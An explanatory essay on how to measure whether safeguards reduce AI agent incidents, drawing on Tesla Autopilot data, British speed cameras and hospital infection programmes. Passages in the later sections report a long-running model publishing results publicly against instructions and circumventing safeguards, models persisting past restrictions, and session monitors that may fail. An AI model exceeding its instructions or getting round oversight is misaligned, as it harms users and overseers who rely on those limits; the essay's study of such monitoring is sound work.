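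In May 2018, before the data came out, the regulator told reporters that its figure came from only a "cursory comparison" and that it "did not assess the effectiveness of this technology" (Insurance Journal (2018)). It had wanted to see whether cars with Autosteer crashed more often, which might have justified further investigation. In response to the 2019 analysis, it said only that it was reviewing the report "with interest" (Insurance Journal (2019)).

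Tesla objected that the analysis had dismissed all but 5,714 of the 43,781 cars and covered only about 0.5% of the miles Teslas had driven by 2019. Randy Whitfield, the data company's president, replied, "We dismissed nothing" (Jalopnik's *Feds' Tesla Autosteer Safety Investigation Was Bullshit*). His report accounts for every car and shows how each group affected the result. Tesla's objection about mileage is irrelevant, because miles driven in 2018 can't replace miles missing from a calculation about 2016.

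Tesla also cited its own newer figures, from the last quarter of 2018, of one crash per 2.9 million miles with Autopilot on and one per 1.6 million with it off. These figures have a different exposure problem, because Tesla's manual told drivers to use Autosteer only on highways, which have fewer crashes per mile than city streets. Even a complete count of miles gives a misleading comparison if one group's miles were safer to begin with.

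### What to divide agent incidents by

Agents have no obvious equivalent of the mile as a measure of exposure. *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance* (Santoro, 2026) describes the same difficulty in hospitals. The denominator could be the number of AI model outputs, clinicians' responses to AI recommendations, or patient encounters in which an AI system is active. A single hospital stay can trigger hundreds of outputs, so the same harms would produce very different rates depending on the denominator. Santoro adds that each choice implies a different view of who is responsible.

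For agents, there are at least six plausible units:

| Unit | What can change the rate without a change in safety |
|---|---|
| Users | One person goes from running a single agent to running fifty |
| Sessions | A product update changes when one session ends and the next begins |
| Tasks | Customers hand over longer or harder tasks |
| Tool calls | Agents retry blocked actions, which adds calls but no extra work |
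| Agent-hours | Agents spend more time waiting, or a faster model does more in each hour |
| Hours with write access | Agents hold permission to change data for longer without using it |

Hours with write access are the closest measure of an agent's opportunity to delete data. But they would be the wrong measure for data leaks, because an agent can leak data with read-only access.

Suppose an operator much larger than the one in the running example adopts a safeguard just as its customers start giving its agents longer tasks.

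| | Before | After |
|---|---:|---:|
| Tasks | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Average length | 6 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Agent-hours | 10,000 | 25,000 |
| Incidents | 60 | 90 |
| Incidents per 1,000 tasks | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Incidents per 1,000 agent-hours | 6.0 | 3.6 |

The rate per task rose by 50%, while the rate per hour fell by 40%. If the incidents were independent, the 95% intervals are about 1.08 to 2.08 for the per-task rate ratio and 0.43 to 0.83 for the per-hour rate ratio. Both changes are statistically significant, so a customer and the operator could each use a reasonable analysis to support opposite conclusions about the same safeguard.

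Separating short tasks of about 4 minutes from long ones of about 24 minutes shows what happened:

| | Tasks before | Incidents before | Tasks after | Incidents after | Rate ratio per task |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Short tasks | 90,000 | 36 | 45,000 | 11 | 0.61 |
| Long tasks | 10,000 | 24 | 55,000 | 79 | 0.60 |

The rate per task fell by about 40% in both groups. It rose overall because long tasks, which were six times as likely to cause an incident, went from a tenth of the work to more than half. This kind of reversal is called Simpson's paradox. At the old rates, the new mix of tasks would have produced 45 × 0.4 + 55 × 2.4 = 150 incidents, so the actual total of 90 is an improvement. Dividing by agent-hours gave the right answer here because the risk of a task was proportional to its length.

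The same totals could also occur if safety had worsened. Suppose customers asked for exactly the same work as before, and tasks took 9 minutes longer only because agents were waiting for a person to approve their actions. The waiting would add 15,000 agent-hours but no new opportunities to delete data. The rise from 60 to 90 incidents would then be a real deterioration, but the rate per hour wouldn't show it. Sorting tasks by duration wouldn't help, because the safeguard itself changed how long they took. The operator would need to sort them by something the safeguard can't affect, such as what the customer requested.

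An operator can log all of these quantities, but outsiders depend on what companies publish, which is mostly numbers of users. Mengesha and colleagues used public figures showing that ChatGPT had 140 million weekly users in January 2024 and about 850 million in December 2025. OpenAI has also published the share of its users whose conversations show signs of suicidal planning, though as of May 2026 Google had released no equivalent for Gemini. Anthropic gave the number of test runs in its July review, but that number doesn't measure how much its customers use agents. Companies generally don't publish counts of tasks, tool calls or hours with write access, broken down by model and month.

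The number of firms that have adopted agents is a poor measure of exposure. Santoro points out that an estimated 99% of Fortune 500 companies use software to track job applicants, but nobody knows how many hiring decisions AI shapes. Adoption in that market can hardly rise further, while the number of automated decisions could still grow several times over.

### Two trends instead of one count

When nobody publishes the right denominator, an analyst can try to estimate it. Mengesha and colleagues propose a framework that begins with a question specifying the subject at risk, the opportunity for harm, the risk event to count, and the timeframe. The question takes the form "Among [subject] that [opportunity], how many [risk event] per [timeframe]?" For the operator in the running example, it might be "Among customer databases that an agent can change, how many suffer an unauthorised deletion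 per half-year?"

The analyst then estimates total harm and total exposure in two periods, using the best evidence available. Direct measurement comes first, then a combination of partial sources, then the judgement of experts. If the plausible range of expert estimates spans more than a factor of 100, or the experts can't agree, the analyst gives no estimate. Comparing the growth of harm with the growth of exposure shows whether harm per use is rising or falling, and the two directions give one of four trajectories:

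| | Exposure rising | Exposure falling |
|---|---|---|
| **Harm per use rising** | Escalating | Concentrating |
| **Harm per use falling** | Mitigating | Receding |

A question is "unclassifiable" if the evidence can't establish either direction, as was the case for AI-enabled cyberattacks on large financial firms. Breaches at firms known to be large fell from 117 to 50 in one set of annual reports, while breaches across the financial sector rose from 927 to 1,300. Nobody had a usable count of attempted attacks. An analyst under pressure to produce a trend could have picked either series, so a formal option to abstain is useful.

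The category names imply slightly too much. The researchers say that "Mitigating" suggests existing safeguards are working, but harm per use could fall for other reasons, such as a change in who uses the system.

In their main case, on chatbots and self-harm, total harm rose while harm per use fell. No company publishes how many conversations about self-harm take place across all chatbots, or how many bad responses those conversations contain. The researchers took the 18% of ChatGPT's weekly users who are in the United States, then used ChatGPT's share of web traffic to scale that number up to the whole market. This gave about 34 million weekly US chatbot users in January 2024 and 243 million in December 2025. They assumed that 0.15% of these users had a relevant conversation each week, OpenAI's figure from October 2025.

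The data on the share of bad responses also came from OpenAI, which had tested its models on difficult conversations about self-harm. The researchers estimated the share at 60% through July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October. On these estimates, nothing improved for the first 19 months, and then newer models cut the share sharply. The annual averages were 60% for 2024 and 33% for 2025, so someone who saw only those figures would wrongly credit a policy from early 2025 with the improvement.

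Incident databases would have given a very different impression. A search of the AI Incident Database found two matching incidents for 2024, with one victim each, and 12 for 2025, with an estimated total of 10,014 to 110,025 cases of harm. Nearly all of the increase in cases came from two entries, one about OpenAI's statement on its users and one about harmful chatbot characters on several platforms.

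To allow for error, the researchers treat each estimate of harm and exposure as the middle of a range and draw values from those ranges many times. With errors of up to a factor of two for harm and 1.5 for exposure, they report 58.6% for Mitigating, 31.6% for Unclassifiable and 9.8% for Escalating. Harm per conversation falls in about 82% of these draws and rises in about 14%. The method then reduces the total weight on the four trajectories to the difference, about 68%, and treats the rest as unclassifiable, so the 58.6% is not the probability that chatbots became safer per conversation.

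The simulation also draws harm and exposure independently, although the researchers calculated harm by multiplying exposure by the share of bad responses. If they overestimated the number of users, both figures would be too high by the same proportion and the rate would not change. Almost all the uncertainty about the rate comes from OpenAI's test results and how well they represent ordinary conversations on ChatGPT and its competitors. A factor of two may overstate or understate that uncertainty, and the published data aren't enough to tell.

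### When reporting bias cancels

Mengesha and colleagues prefer trends to totals because stable biases cancel. If the capture share is the fraction of real incidents that reach the record, then

**recorded rate ratio = true rate ratio × (later capture share ÷ earlier capture share)**

The last factor is 1 if the capture share stays the same. A stable share of missing exposure also cancels out. The missing miles would not have biased the regulator's Autosteer comparison if the same fraction had been missing before and after installation.

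However, a stable bias does not cancel out of a percentage change if it adds a fixed number of entries instead of removing a fixed share. Suppose a register contains 20 duplicate or false reports in every period, and real incidents fall from 10 to 5. The recorded total falls from 30 to 25, so a 50% drop looks like a 17% drop.

A change in the mix of incidents can also make recorded totals misleading. The researchers say news databases are much more likely to include sudden, dramatic harm to English-speaking consumers than slow or diffuse harm. Suppose a register always captures half of all major outages but only 5% of small unauthorised edits. In the first period, agents cause 100 outages and 1,000 edits, and the register contains 50 of each. In the second, they cause 40 outages and 1,200 edits, and it contains 20 and 60. Recorded incidents fall by 20% although the real total rises by 13%.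 Comparing each type separately would avoid this error.

The argument for cancellation assumes that the way of measuring stays fixed, as the researchers acknowledge, and that assumption is hard to defend for agents in 2026. After OpenAI's disclosure in July, Anthropic searched old records that it might otherwise have left alone. New registers opened, and US agencies published a new definition in October. Older registers may not have been stable either, even if their rules didn't change. By spring 2026, 123 named contributors had supplied 84% of the AI Incident Database's 5,866 submissions. Most of them submit articles they happen to come across, so the database's coverage of agents depends on what the press reports and what those contributors read.

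The capture share for agent incidents probably rose over the year. If so, a recorded increase exaggerates any real one, and a recorded fall understates the real fall. Nobody knows how much the capture share changed, but a rise of a few percentage points can be enough to change the conclusion. Suppose a register's count goes from 40 incidents in the first half of the year to 90 in the second, while agents run 50% more tasks. The recorded rate ratio is 90 ÷ 40 ÷ 1.5, or 1.5. If the capture share rose from 4% to 6%, the true ratio is 1, and if it rose to 8%, the true rate fell by 25%. To tell these cases apart, we would have to know both the capture share and the number of tasks quite precisely, and for most public records of agents neither is known even roughly. Under the framework's rules, the overall trend in agent incidents for 2026 is therefore unclassifiable.

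## What would have changed without the policy

Suppose the operator in the running example kept its definition fixed, missed no incidents and knew exactly how many tasks its agents ran. A fall of two thirds in its incident rate still wouldn't show what the safeguard did, because the rate might have changed without it:

**observed rate ratio = effect of the policy × (later rate without the policy ÷ earlier rate)**

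The top of the fraction is the counterfactual, which is the rate the half-year would have had without the policy. A before-and-after comparison assumes that the fraction equals 1. The operator can't observe the counterfactual, even with better counting, and has to estimate it from other evidence, such as the records of similar operators, the trend in earlier years and a list of what else changed.

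### Policies that follow a bad run

The operator added its approval step after a half-year with 6 incidents, and might not have added it after a half-year with none. Organisations tend to adopt safety policies when their incident counts are unusually high, and an unusually high count is usually due in part to bad luck. The bad luck is unlikely to repeat, so the next count tends to be lower whether or not the organisation changes anything, an effect called regression to the mean.

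To estimate its size, the operator needs to know how it compares with others. Say that many operators run similar agents on the same number of tasks, and that they record 2 incidents per half-year on average. Some have safer agents than others, and a number called the shape parameter, k, describes how much their true rates differ. (A small k means large differences.) Road safety researchers combine the group's average with the site's own count in what they call an empirical Bayes estimate:

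**expected count = w × group mean + (1 − w) × observed count, where w = k ÷ (k + group mean)**

If k is 2, then w is 2 ÷ (2 + 2), or one half, and the operator's expected count is ½ × 2 + ½ × 6, or 4. Its incidents should therefore fall by a third, from 6 to 4, in the next half-year without any intervention. Staff recorded 2 incidents after the safeguard, so the best estimate is that it cut incidents by half instead of two thirds.

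The weight w is the share of the variation between operators' counts that comes from chance. Chance contributes a variance equal to the mean, here 2, and differences in true rates contribute the squared mean divided by k, also 2. If all operators were equally safe, chance would explain all the variation, w would be 1, and the best forecast for an operator with 6 incidents would be the group mean of 2. Analysts can find k from the group's counts by dividing the squared mean by the amount by which the variance exceeds the mean.

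Regression to the mean is stronger when incidents are rarer. With a group mean of 0.2 and the same k, w rises to 0.91. An operator that records one incident, five times the average, should expect 0.27 incidents in the next period, a fall of 73%.

*Estimating Safety by the Empirical Bayes Method*, a tutorial by Hauer, Harwood and colleagues, introduces the method. *HSM Part C*, guidance from the Texas transport department (TxDOT), notes that the bias can go in either direction, since counts tend to rise after an unusually quiet period. An operator that dropped its approval step after six months without incidents would probably see more incidents afterwards and might wrongly blame the decision.

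A larger sample doesn't help. Suppose a regulator oversees 1,600 operators with the same mean and k, and orders every operator with 6 or more incidents to adopt a safeguard that does nothing. About 100 operators qualify, with around 725 incidents between them. In the next half-year they would have about 463 on average, a fall of 36%. The p-value would be tiny, because the coin-tossing test checks only whether the rate stayed the same and doesn't account for how the regulator chose the operators. Incidents at the other 1,500 would rise by about 11%, and someone might conclude that those operators needed the safeguard too.

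If the regulator had instead imposed the safeguard on every operator from a date fixed in advance, some operators would by chance have had unusually few incidents in the half-year before it, and others unusually many. The errors would have largely cancelled out.

### The British speed cameras

In road safety, the "group" is usually a statistical model of similar sites. Maher (2013) works through an example in *Statistical Advice*, a report for Transport Scotland. The site had 8 injury collisions in the three years before it got a speed camera and 10 in the eight years after, a 53% fall in the annual rate. Based on the site's length, traffic and junctions, the model predicts 6.12 collisions for the earlier period. With k at 1.92, the prediction gets a weight of 0.24, and the combined estimate for that period is 0.24 × 6.12 + 0.76 × 8, or 7.55. After an allowance for the national decline in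 collisions, a site with that baseline and no camera would have had about 16.5 collisions in the later period, so the 10 that occurred were 39.5% fewer than expected.

The correction was much larger in the national evaluation of Britain's speed cameras, which covered more than 4,000 sites in 38 areas. A site generally needed a minimum number of recent collisions to qualify for a camera, and the years used for this count often overlapped with the baseline. *The national safety camera programme* (Gains, Nordstrom and colleagues, 2005) reported that 42% fewer people were killed or seriously injured at the sites after cameras arrived. This figure allowed for the long-term trend but, as the evaluators stated, not for regression to the mean.

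An appendix to the evaluation did allow for regression to the mean, at 216 urban sites where fatal and serious collisions had fallen by 54%. Maher, who co-wrote the appendix, attributes 34 of the 54 percentage points to regression, 10 to trend and 10 to the cameras. So for every 100 earlier collisions, about 56 would have occurred in the later period without cameras, and 46 did occur. The cameras therefore prevented about 18% of the collisions that would otherwise have happened. An analyst who corrected only for trend would have compared 46 with 90 and concluded that the cameras prevented 49%.

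Allsop (2010), in *The Effectiveness of Speed Cameras*, a review for a motoring charity, argues that the appendix probably overcorrected. The 216 sites were not typical, since two thirds of the fixed cameras among them were in Staffordshire, where deaths and serious injuries at camera sites had risen slightly. The reference model was also doubtful, because it represented all classified roads with 30 or 40 mph limits in six counties. Camera sites needed a history of speed-related collisions, and local engineers and police officers had chosen them over other candidates, so they were probably more dangerous than average even in an ordinary year. If so, the model's mean was too low, and some of the sites' real danger was treated as bad luck. Allsop quotes an unnamed analyst who would gladly allow for regression to the mean if given an appropriate mean.

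Allsop also made a rough check that needs no reference group. Several areas gave him counts for the three years before the baseline, including 757 serious collisions or casualties. Following the national trend, that number would have fallen to about 681 in the baseline years. It was actually 910, so about a quarter of the baseline figure looks like a chance excess. Reducing the national baseline by a quarter cuts the estimated fall in deaths and serious injuries from 47% to 29% at fixed urban cameras, and from 35% to 13% at mobile ones.

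Changes in speed also suggest that the cameras reduced casualties. Average speeds fell by about 16% at fixed urban cameras, and deaths and serious injuries vary with roughly the cube of speed, which implies a fall of about 41%. At mobile urban sites, speeds fell by only 3.5%, which implies a fall of about 10%. Allsop weighed all this evidence and judged that fixed urban cameras cut deaths and serious injuries by 35 to 40%, and mobile urban ones by 15 to 30%. These estimates have no formal interval, but the speed measurements make it hard to believe that regression to the mean explains the whole fall in casualties, at least at fixed cameras.

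Regression to the mean also affected rare outcomes more than common ones. In *Costing lives or saving lives*, Mountain, Hirst and Maher (2004) studied 62 fixed cameras. All injury accidents near the cameras fell by 26%, and the researchers attributed a fall of 25% to the cameras. The much rarer fatal and serious accidents fell by 34%, but the researchers attributed a fall of only 11% to the cameras, with a 95% interval from a fall of 26% to a rise of 9%. Of those 11 percentage points, 5 came from traffic moving to other roads, where it could cause accidents too.

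A division of this kind can look far more precise than it is. North Yorkshire PFCC's *The Evaluation of Mobile Road Safety Cameras in North Yorkshire* (2017) reports a fall from 46 casualties to 33, and attributes 4.5 of the 13 to regression to the mean, 0.5 to trend and 8 to the cameras. If the two periods were equally long, a test of the whole fall gives a p-value of about 0.18. The uncertainty is greater still because one crash can injure several people.

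### No comparable group for agents

Operators of AI agents have no equivalent of the road models. Building one would require counts from many operators that run similar agents, use the same case definition and measure exposure in the same way. Public registers can't provide these counts, partly because they leave out operators with no incidents. With a mean of 2 incidents per half-year and a k of 2, a quarter of operators would record none in a given half-year. An analyst who averaged only the operators in a register would get 2.7 instead of 2, even if the register included every incident.

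The result depends heavily on which group is chosen. In the table, k is 2 and the operator still records 6 incidents before its safeguard and 2 after.

| Group mean | Expected next count without the safeguard | Fall from regression alone | Estimated effect of the safeguard |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 2.7 | 56% | 25% cut |
| 2 | 4.0 | 33% | 50% cut |
| 4 | 5.3 | 11% | 63% cut |

A mean of 1 might suit operators whose agents mostly read data, and a mean of 4 might suit operators whose agents edit data all day. The operator could defend either mean, but would be tempted to choose 4.

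A group's average also goes out of date. Mountain and colleagues used a road model based on accidents from the 1980s and early 1990s, so they lowered its predictions by 2% a year, or 24% in total for a typical camera. Roads change slowly enough for this to work. By comparison, Mengesha and colleagues estimate that self-driving car crashes per million miles fell by more than 40% in a single year.

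The operator has many customers, and using them as the group would help if it gave the safeguard only to those with the worst records. But if the whole company had an unlucky half-year, the average across its customers would be too high as well. The operator's earlier half-years would then be a better guide, provided that its agents had not changed much. An insurer that covers many operators may be the first organisation with a suitable group.

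The operator can avoid the need for a comparison group if some time passes between the decision to add a safeguard and its introduction. Incidents in that gap give an unbiased baseline because the bad run that prompted the decision is over. Maher cites a study of 906 road sites with a gap of at least six months. Accidents after treatment were 43% lower than before the decision but 23% lower than in the gap, which implies that they had already fallen by about 26% before treatment. For the operator, however, a three-month gap would contain only about 2 incidents, and few customers would be happy for it to leave a known danger in place to improve its statistics.

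### Infections that were already falling

The normal level to which an unusual count regresses may itself change over time. Across Scotland, the annual number of fatal and serious accidents fell by 41% between 2001 and 2011. At 288 of the country's camera sites, Maher counted 743 such accidents in the three-year baselines and 726 in the later periods, which averaged 7.5 years. At the baseline rate, the later periods would have had about 1,860 accidents, so the raw fall is 61%. When he scaled each site's baseline by the national trend, the expected number dropped to 1,359 and the fall to 47%, before any correction for regression. This assumes that camera sites would have followed the national trend without cameras. If cameras contributed to that trend, the adjustment also removes some of their effect.

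Two hospital programmes against the same infection show how much a trend can matter. The infection enters the blood through central venous catheters, the tubes that intensive care staff place in large veins. In *An Intervention to Decrease Catheter-Related Bloodstream Infections in the ICU*, Peter Pronovost and colleagues (2006) asked units in Michigan to follow five practices, such as using full sterile barriers and promptly removing catheters that patients no longer needed. In the 103 units that reported data, the mean rate fell from 7.7 infections per 1,000 catheter-days (one catheter-day is one patient with a catheter for one day) to 1.4 within 18 months. Using a statistical model, they estimated a reduction of up to 66%. The study had no comparison group.

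England copied the programme between 2009 and 2011 under the name "Matching Michigan". More than 200 intensive care units took part, in four groups that began at different times, so the units still waiting to start served as a comparison. Julian Bion and colleagues (2013) reported that the infection rate in adult units fell from 3.7 to 1.48 per 1,000 catheter-days over 20 months (60%). But infections also fell in units that had not yet started, and the decline did not speed up after staff received the training. Infections that patients caught before reaching intensive care fell in parallel, which a programme inside the units could hardly have caused. Bion and colleagues concluded that the fall was probably part of a wider improvement across the health service.

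A steady fall of 60% over 20 months is about 4.5% a month. A unit that compared the six months before it joined with the six months after would have found a 24% drop in infections even if joining had no effect. Without the staggered start, England's figures would have looked like a successful repeat of Michigan's.

The five practices may still work. *Explaining Matching Michigan*, for which researchers observed staff at work, reports that versions of these practices were already in wide use in every unit observed, including two outside the programme. The waiting units therefore showed what happens without the programme, not what happens without the practices, and the programme may have added little because its methods had already spread. An evaluation of agent safeguards could run into the same problem. If most operators already require approval for deletions, a new rule requiring it will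 appear to do nothing, however many deletions the approvals prevent.

In 16 of the 17 participating units in that study, staff said they had started collecting infection data because of the programme, so most had no reliable earlier figures from which to estimate a trend. *Bloodstream Infections in Critical Care Units in England*, a later report on national surveillance, notes that detection, diagnosis and reporting varied substantially during the programme. Counting infections may itself reduce them. *Expert consensus-based clinical practice guidelines management of intravascular catheters* suggests that units in a surveillance network have fewer infections, though it labels this as expert opinion and cites only two studies, neither a randomised trial. Similarly, engineers may watch their agents more closely if they know that somebody is counting deletions.

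The English result raises a doubt about Michigan that the original data aren't enough to settle. The two reductions, 66% and 60%, are close in size and took about the same time, so a background decline as steep as England's could account for most of Michigan's reduction. But Michigan may not have had such a decline several years earlier, when the practices were less common.

An operator with few incidents can't reliably estimate what would have happened without a safeguard by extending its own trend. Suppose it recorded 6 incidents in the six months before the safeguard and 2 in the six months after. If 4 of the first 6 came in the first quarter and 2 in the second, continued halving would predict 1.5 for the next half-year, and the safeguard would look slightly harmful. If 2 came in the first quarter and 4 in the second, continued doubling would predict 24, and the safeguard would seem to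 have prevented 22. Chance could easily produce either split at a constant rate.

### Four measures at once

When an organisation takes an incident seriously, it rarely stops at one measure. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), published on 20 July, describes a model that the company had built to work alone for long periods. During limited internal use, staff saw unwanted behaviour that their existing tests had not revealed. In one case, the model published its results in a public code repository although it had instructions to post them only on the company's Slack. The company paused access and made four changes before restoring it to a limited degree:

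- It built new evaluations from the failures it had observed.
- It trained the model to take fewer unwanted actions, partly by making it better at remembering instructions during long tasks.
- It added a monitor that follows a whole session, not just single actions, and can pause the session and alert the user.
- It gave users better ways to inspect sessions and intervene.

OpenAI reports no serious circumvention of its safeguards in the "several weeks" since access resumed. It doesn't say how many serious cases there were before the pause, or how many sessions the model ran in either period, so outsiders can't calculate a rate. If serious cases had occurred about once every four weeks, there would be a 37% chance of seeing none in four weeks even with an unchanged model. The pause itself certainly prevented incidents, but only because the model ran no sessions during it.

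The evidence for the whole package is somewhat better than a few quiet weeks. The company replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved, with the new safeguards in place, and reports that they caught considerably more misaligned actions. It judged every action they missed to be of low severity. This is direct evidence that the monitoring works on known failures. It is less clear whether it works on new kinds of failure, especially if the company designed the monitor with the replayed cases in mind.

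Regression to the mean also applies to the replays. OpenAI chose these situations because the model had misbehaved in them. Suppose the model misbehaves in 30% of attempts at each one. A replay with no safeguards would then show misbehaviour in 30% of cases instead of 100%, which looks like a 70% improvement. The company acknowledges in a footnote that the model doesn't always repeat the same action. This variation would badly distort a count of misaligned actions, but it matters less for the share of them that the monitor catches.

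How much each measure contributed is mostly unknown. New evaluations prevent incidents only when developers change something in response, so their effect overlaps with that of the training. The company says memory training kept the model aligned over longer sessions but gives no figures, and it reports no separate result for the user controls.

Even with full records, the credit each measure gets can depend on the order in which we consider them. In an invented example, training halves the number of harmful attempts and a monitor stops 80% of those that remain.

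| Measures in place | Harmful attempts | Stopped by the monitor | Completed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Neither | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Training only | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Monitor only | 100 | 80 | 20 |
| Both | 50 | 40 | 10 |

Training prevents 50 completed actions if it is introduced first, but only 10 if the monitor is already in place. A developer that introduces both together sees only the first and last rows, and can't divide the 90 prevented actions between training and the monitor without choosing an order. Logging attempts as well as completed actions can still help, because a fall in attempts suggests that the training had an effect, and a rise in the share of attempts stopped suggests that the monitor did.

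Zvi Mowshowitz centred his criticism on this distinction in his newsletter, thezvi. He had hoped to read that the model now rarely attempts misaligned actions, but instead read that the safeguards catch most of them. He also inferred that some less serious circumventions had probably occurred since access resumed, which is plausible but unconfirmed. His broader point was that a monitor may fail as models become more capable. A low count of completed actions now may therefore not predict a low count later.

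None of this makes the company's decision unreasonable. To decide whether to restore access, it only needed to know whether the four measures were good enough together, not which of them was effective. Other developers do need to know which was effective if they can adopt only one. OpenAI also needs to know this when it relaxes a measure. It has already been adjusting the safeguards since access resumed to interrupt users less often, so the later period doesn't represent one fixed policy either.

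### A new model every few weeks

The model OpenAI brought back after its pause had received extra training, so the company was no longer testing its safeguards on the system that had misbehaved. Operators face a similar problem whenever they switch to a new model, which some do every few weeks. By the time anyone has enough incidents to evaluate a policy, it may apply to a different system.

A new model can greatly raise or lower the incident rate. OpenAI says that its earlier models usually stopped when they reached a restriction, whereas its long-running model often kept trying. An operator that switched from an earlier model to the long-running one could record more incidents even with a useful safeguard in place. In Anthropic's simulations, by contrast, the two newer models took severely harmful actions more than 60% less often than Claude Mythos 5, so switching to either would have lowered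 the rate in that scenario without any change of policy.

An evaluator could compare incidents from the same model with and without the safeguard, but frequent model changes can leave too little data. If the operator changes models every six weeks, only the model in use on the day the safeguard starts will run under both conditions, for an average of three weeks each. At the operator's old rate, three weeks would produce about 0.7 incidents, but a reliable test for a halving of the rate needs about 46. If the operator introduces the safeguard together with a new model, as is often convenient, no model runs under both conditions. Outsiders can rarely attempt the comparison, because most disclosures don't name the exact model version.

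The operator could instead adjust for the models' different rates, if it knew them. After regression to the mean, it should have expected 4 incidents in the second half-year with the old model alone. Suppose that a new model handled 6,000 of the 10,000 tasks in that period. If the new model causes incidents at three eighths of the old rate, as in Anthropic's simulations, the expected count without the safeguard is 4 × (0.4 + 0.6 × 0.375), or 2.5. With 2 incidents recorded, the estimated cut from the safeguard is 20%. If the new model is more persistent and causes incidents at twice the old rate, the expected count is 6.4 and the estimated cut is 69%.

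## Designs and outcomes that give better evidence

The estimated effect of the operator's safeguard ranged from a 20% cut to a 69% cut, depending on how the new model was assumed to compare with the old one. If the operator had kept some agents running without the safeguard, it could have measured how often the new model causes incidents on its own instead of guessing. If it had also measured something more common than deletions, its conclusion would not depend on 8 events.

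### Trends and comparison groups

An interrupted time series uses many counts on each side of a policy instead of one. The analyst fits an equation to the monthly counts:

**log(expected incidents in month t) = log(tasks in month t) + a + b × t + c × after + d × after × (t − start)**

The variable "after" is 0 before the policy and 1 from the month it starts. The log of tasks is an offset, a term with no coefficient to estimate, and including it makes the rest of the equation describe incidents per task. In the equation, b is the earlier trend, e^c is the rate ratio when the policy starts, and e^d is the factor by which the monthly trend then changes.

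The design assumes that the earlier trend would have continued and that nothing else changed the rate when the policy began. A long, stable record would support the first assumption, but the operator has only six months of data from before the policy. Suppose its 6 earlier incidents came one a month. The 95% interval for the trend then runs from a fall of 37% a month to a rise of 60% a month. Extending that interval over the next six months gives a prediction of anywhere from about 0.3 to 110 incidents. Five years of data at one incident a month would narrow the prediction to between 3.5 and 10, if the agents stayed the same throughout.

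Months with no incidents cause further problems. The equation can handle them, because it takes the logarithm of the expected count, which is never zero. But analysts who take the logarithm of the recorded counts often add 1 first to avoid log(0). If the operator recorded one incident in each of the first six months and in only two of the next six, adding 1 makes a two-thirds drop look like a 37% drop. If no incidents follow the policy, the best estimate of c is minus infinity and d cannot be estimated. Counting by week instead of by month only produces more zeros.

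Difference-in-differences adds a group that didn't adopt the policy:

**log(expected incidents) = log(tasks) + a + b × adopter + c × later + θ × adopter × later**

"Adopter" is 1 for the group with the policy, and "later" is 1 for the second period. The policy's estimated effect, e^θ, is the adopter's rate ratio (later rate divided by earlier rate) divided by the other group's. This estimate is correct if, without the policy, both groups' rates would have changed by the same proportion. Their initial rates can be quite different.

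Suppose a second operator without the safeguard goes from 5 incidents to 4 while the first goes from 6 to 2, with no change in either's number of tasks. The estimate is (2/6) ÷ (4/5), or 0.42, with an approximate 95% interval from 0.05 to 3.3. The comparison removes the effect of any change that affected both operators, but it adds the chance variation of two more small counts. A much larger comparison group, with 50 incidents and then 40, gives the same estimate and an interval from 0.08 to 2.2. Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the first operator's small count of 8 incidents, and no comparison group can reduce that uncertainty.

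If each of the four counts has an expected value of 2, there is a 44% chance that at least one of them is zero, which makes the estimate zero, infinite or undefined. The usual check on the assumption is to see whether the two groups moved together before the policy. Sparse data also weaken this check, because almost any two groups appear to move together when most months have no incidents.

### Introducing a safeguard in random order

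An operator can create its own comparison group by giving customers the safeguard at different times. England's catheter programme had waiting units of this kind, which is how its evaluators learned that infections were already falling. Suppose the operator has 40 customers of similar size and draws lots to divide them into four waves, one month apart. A new model that arrives in the third month affects all 40, so comparing customers within each month separates its effect from the safeguard's. The equation becomes

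**log(expected incidents) = log(tasks) + customer effect + month effect + θ × safeguard on**

Customers and months without incidents contribute nothing to the estimate of θ. This operator has about one incident a month and only three months in which some customers have the safeguard and others don't, so the estimate depends on about three incidents. Even if all three happened to unprotected customers, a useless safeguard would produce that result about 9% of the time.

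Another problem, described in Andrew Goodman-Bacon's *Difference-in-differences with variation in treatment timing* (2021), is that an equation like this one also uses early adopters as a comparison for late ones. If reviewers become careless after a few months, the early adopters' rate rises, which makes the safeguard look more effective for late adopters than it is. Analysts can avoid this by comparing each wave only with customers who are still waiting for the safeguard.

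Large developers can randomise safeguards across live traffic, as Meta did with one for its coding agents. *Wink* (Nanda, Khan et al., 2026) describes this safeguard, which checks an agent's recent steps in the background and inserts a correction when it finds a problem. It looks for everyday failures, such as ignoring an instruction or repeating the same step, which affect about 30% of sessions. For 15 days, Meta switched the safeguard on for half of its traffic. In that half, 5.07% of tool calls failed, compared with 5.29% in the other half, a relative reduction of about 4% (p ≈ 0.01). Engineers also had to step in about 4% less often.

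Without a comparison group, the safeguard would have seemed far more effective, because the agent recovered in 91% of sessions where the safeguard intervened once. But some of those agents would have recovered anyway, and Nanda and colleagues noticed cases in which the agent had corrected itself before a delayed correction arrived. In a separate experiment, the safeguard detected problems in one random group without correcting them. It flagged 18.6% of checks in that group and 15.1% in the group with corrections, which is 19% lower in relative terms. The reported p-value of 0.00003 treats the 8,032 checks as independent, although they came from only 1,470 sessions. If all the checks in a session gave the same result, the p-value would be about 0.07, so the right value is probably between the two.

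Randomising removes bias, but it doesn't produce more incidents. To reliably detect a halving of the incident rate, the operator in the running example would still need about 77,000 tasks in each group, or nearly eight years of work. A developer whose agents ran a million similar tasks a day would have enough tasks in four hours.

For each task, the developer would need to log:

- the task's group, and whether the safeguard was actually on
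- the exact model version, and what the customer asked for before the agent started
- the permissions the agent held and the number of tool calls it made
- every action that the safeguard blocked, or would have blocked in the group without it
- any incident, with the date it happened and the date staff found it, classified by someone who doesn't know the group

In the comparison group, the safeguard can record what it would have blocked without blocking it. The same software then checks both groups for problems, so better detection in one can't distort the comparison. However, the software may identify a harmful action and let it go ahead.

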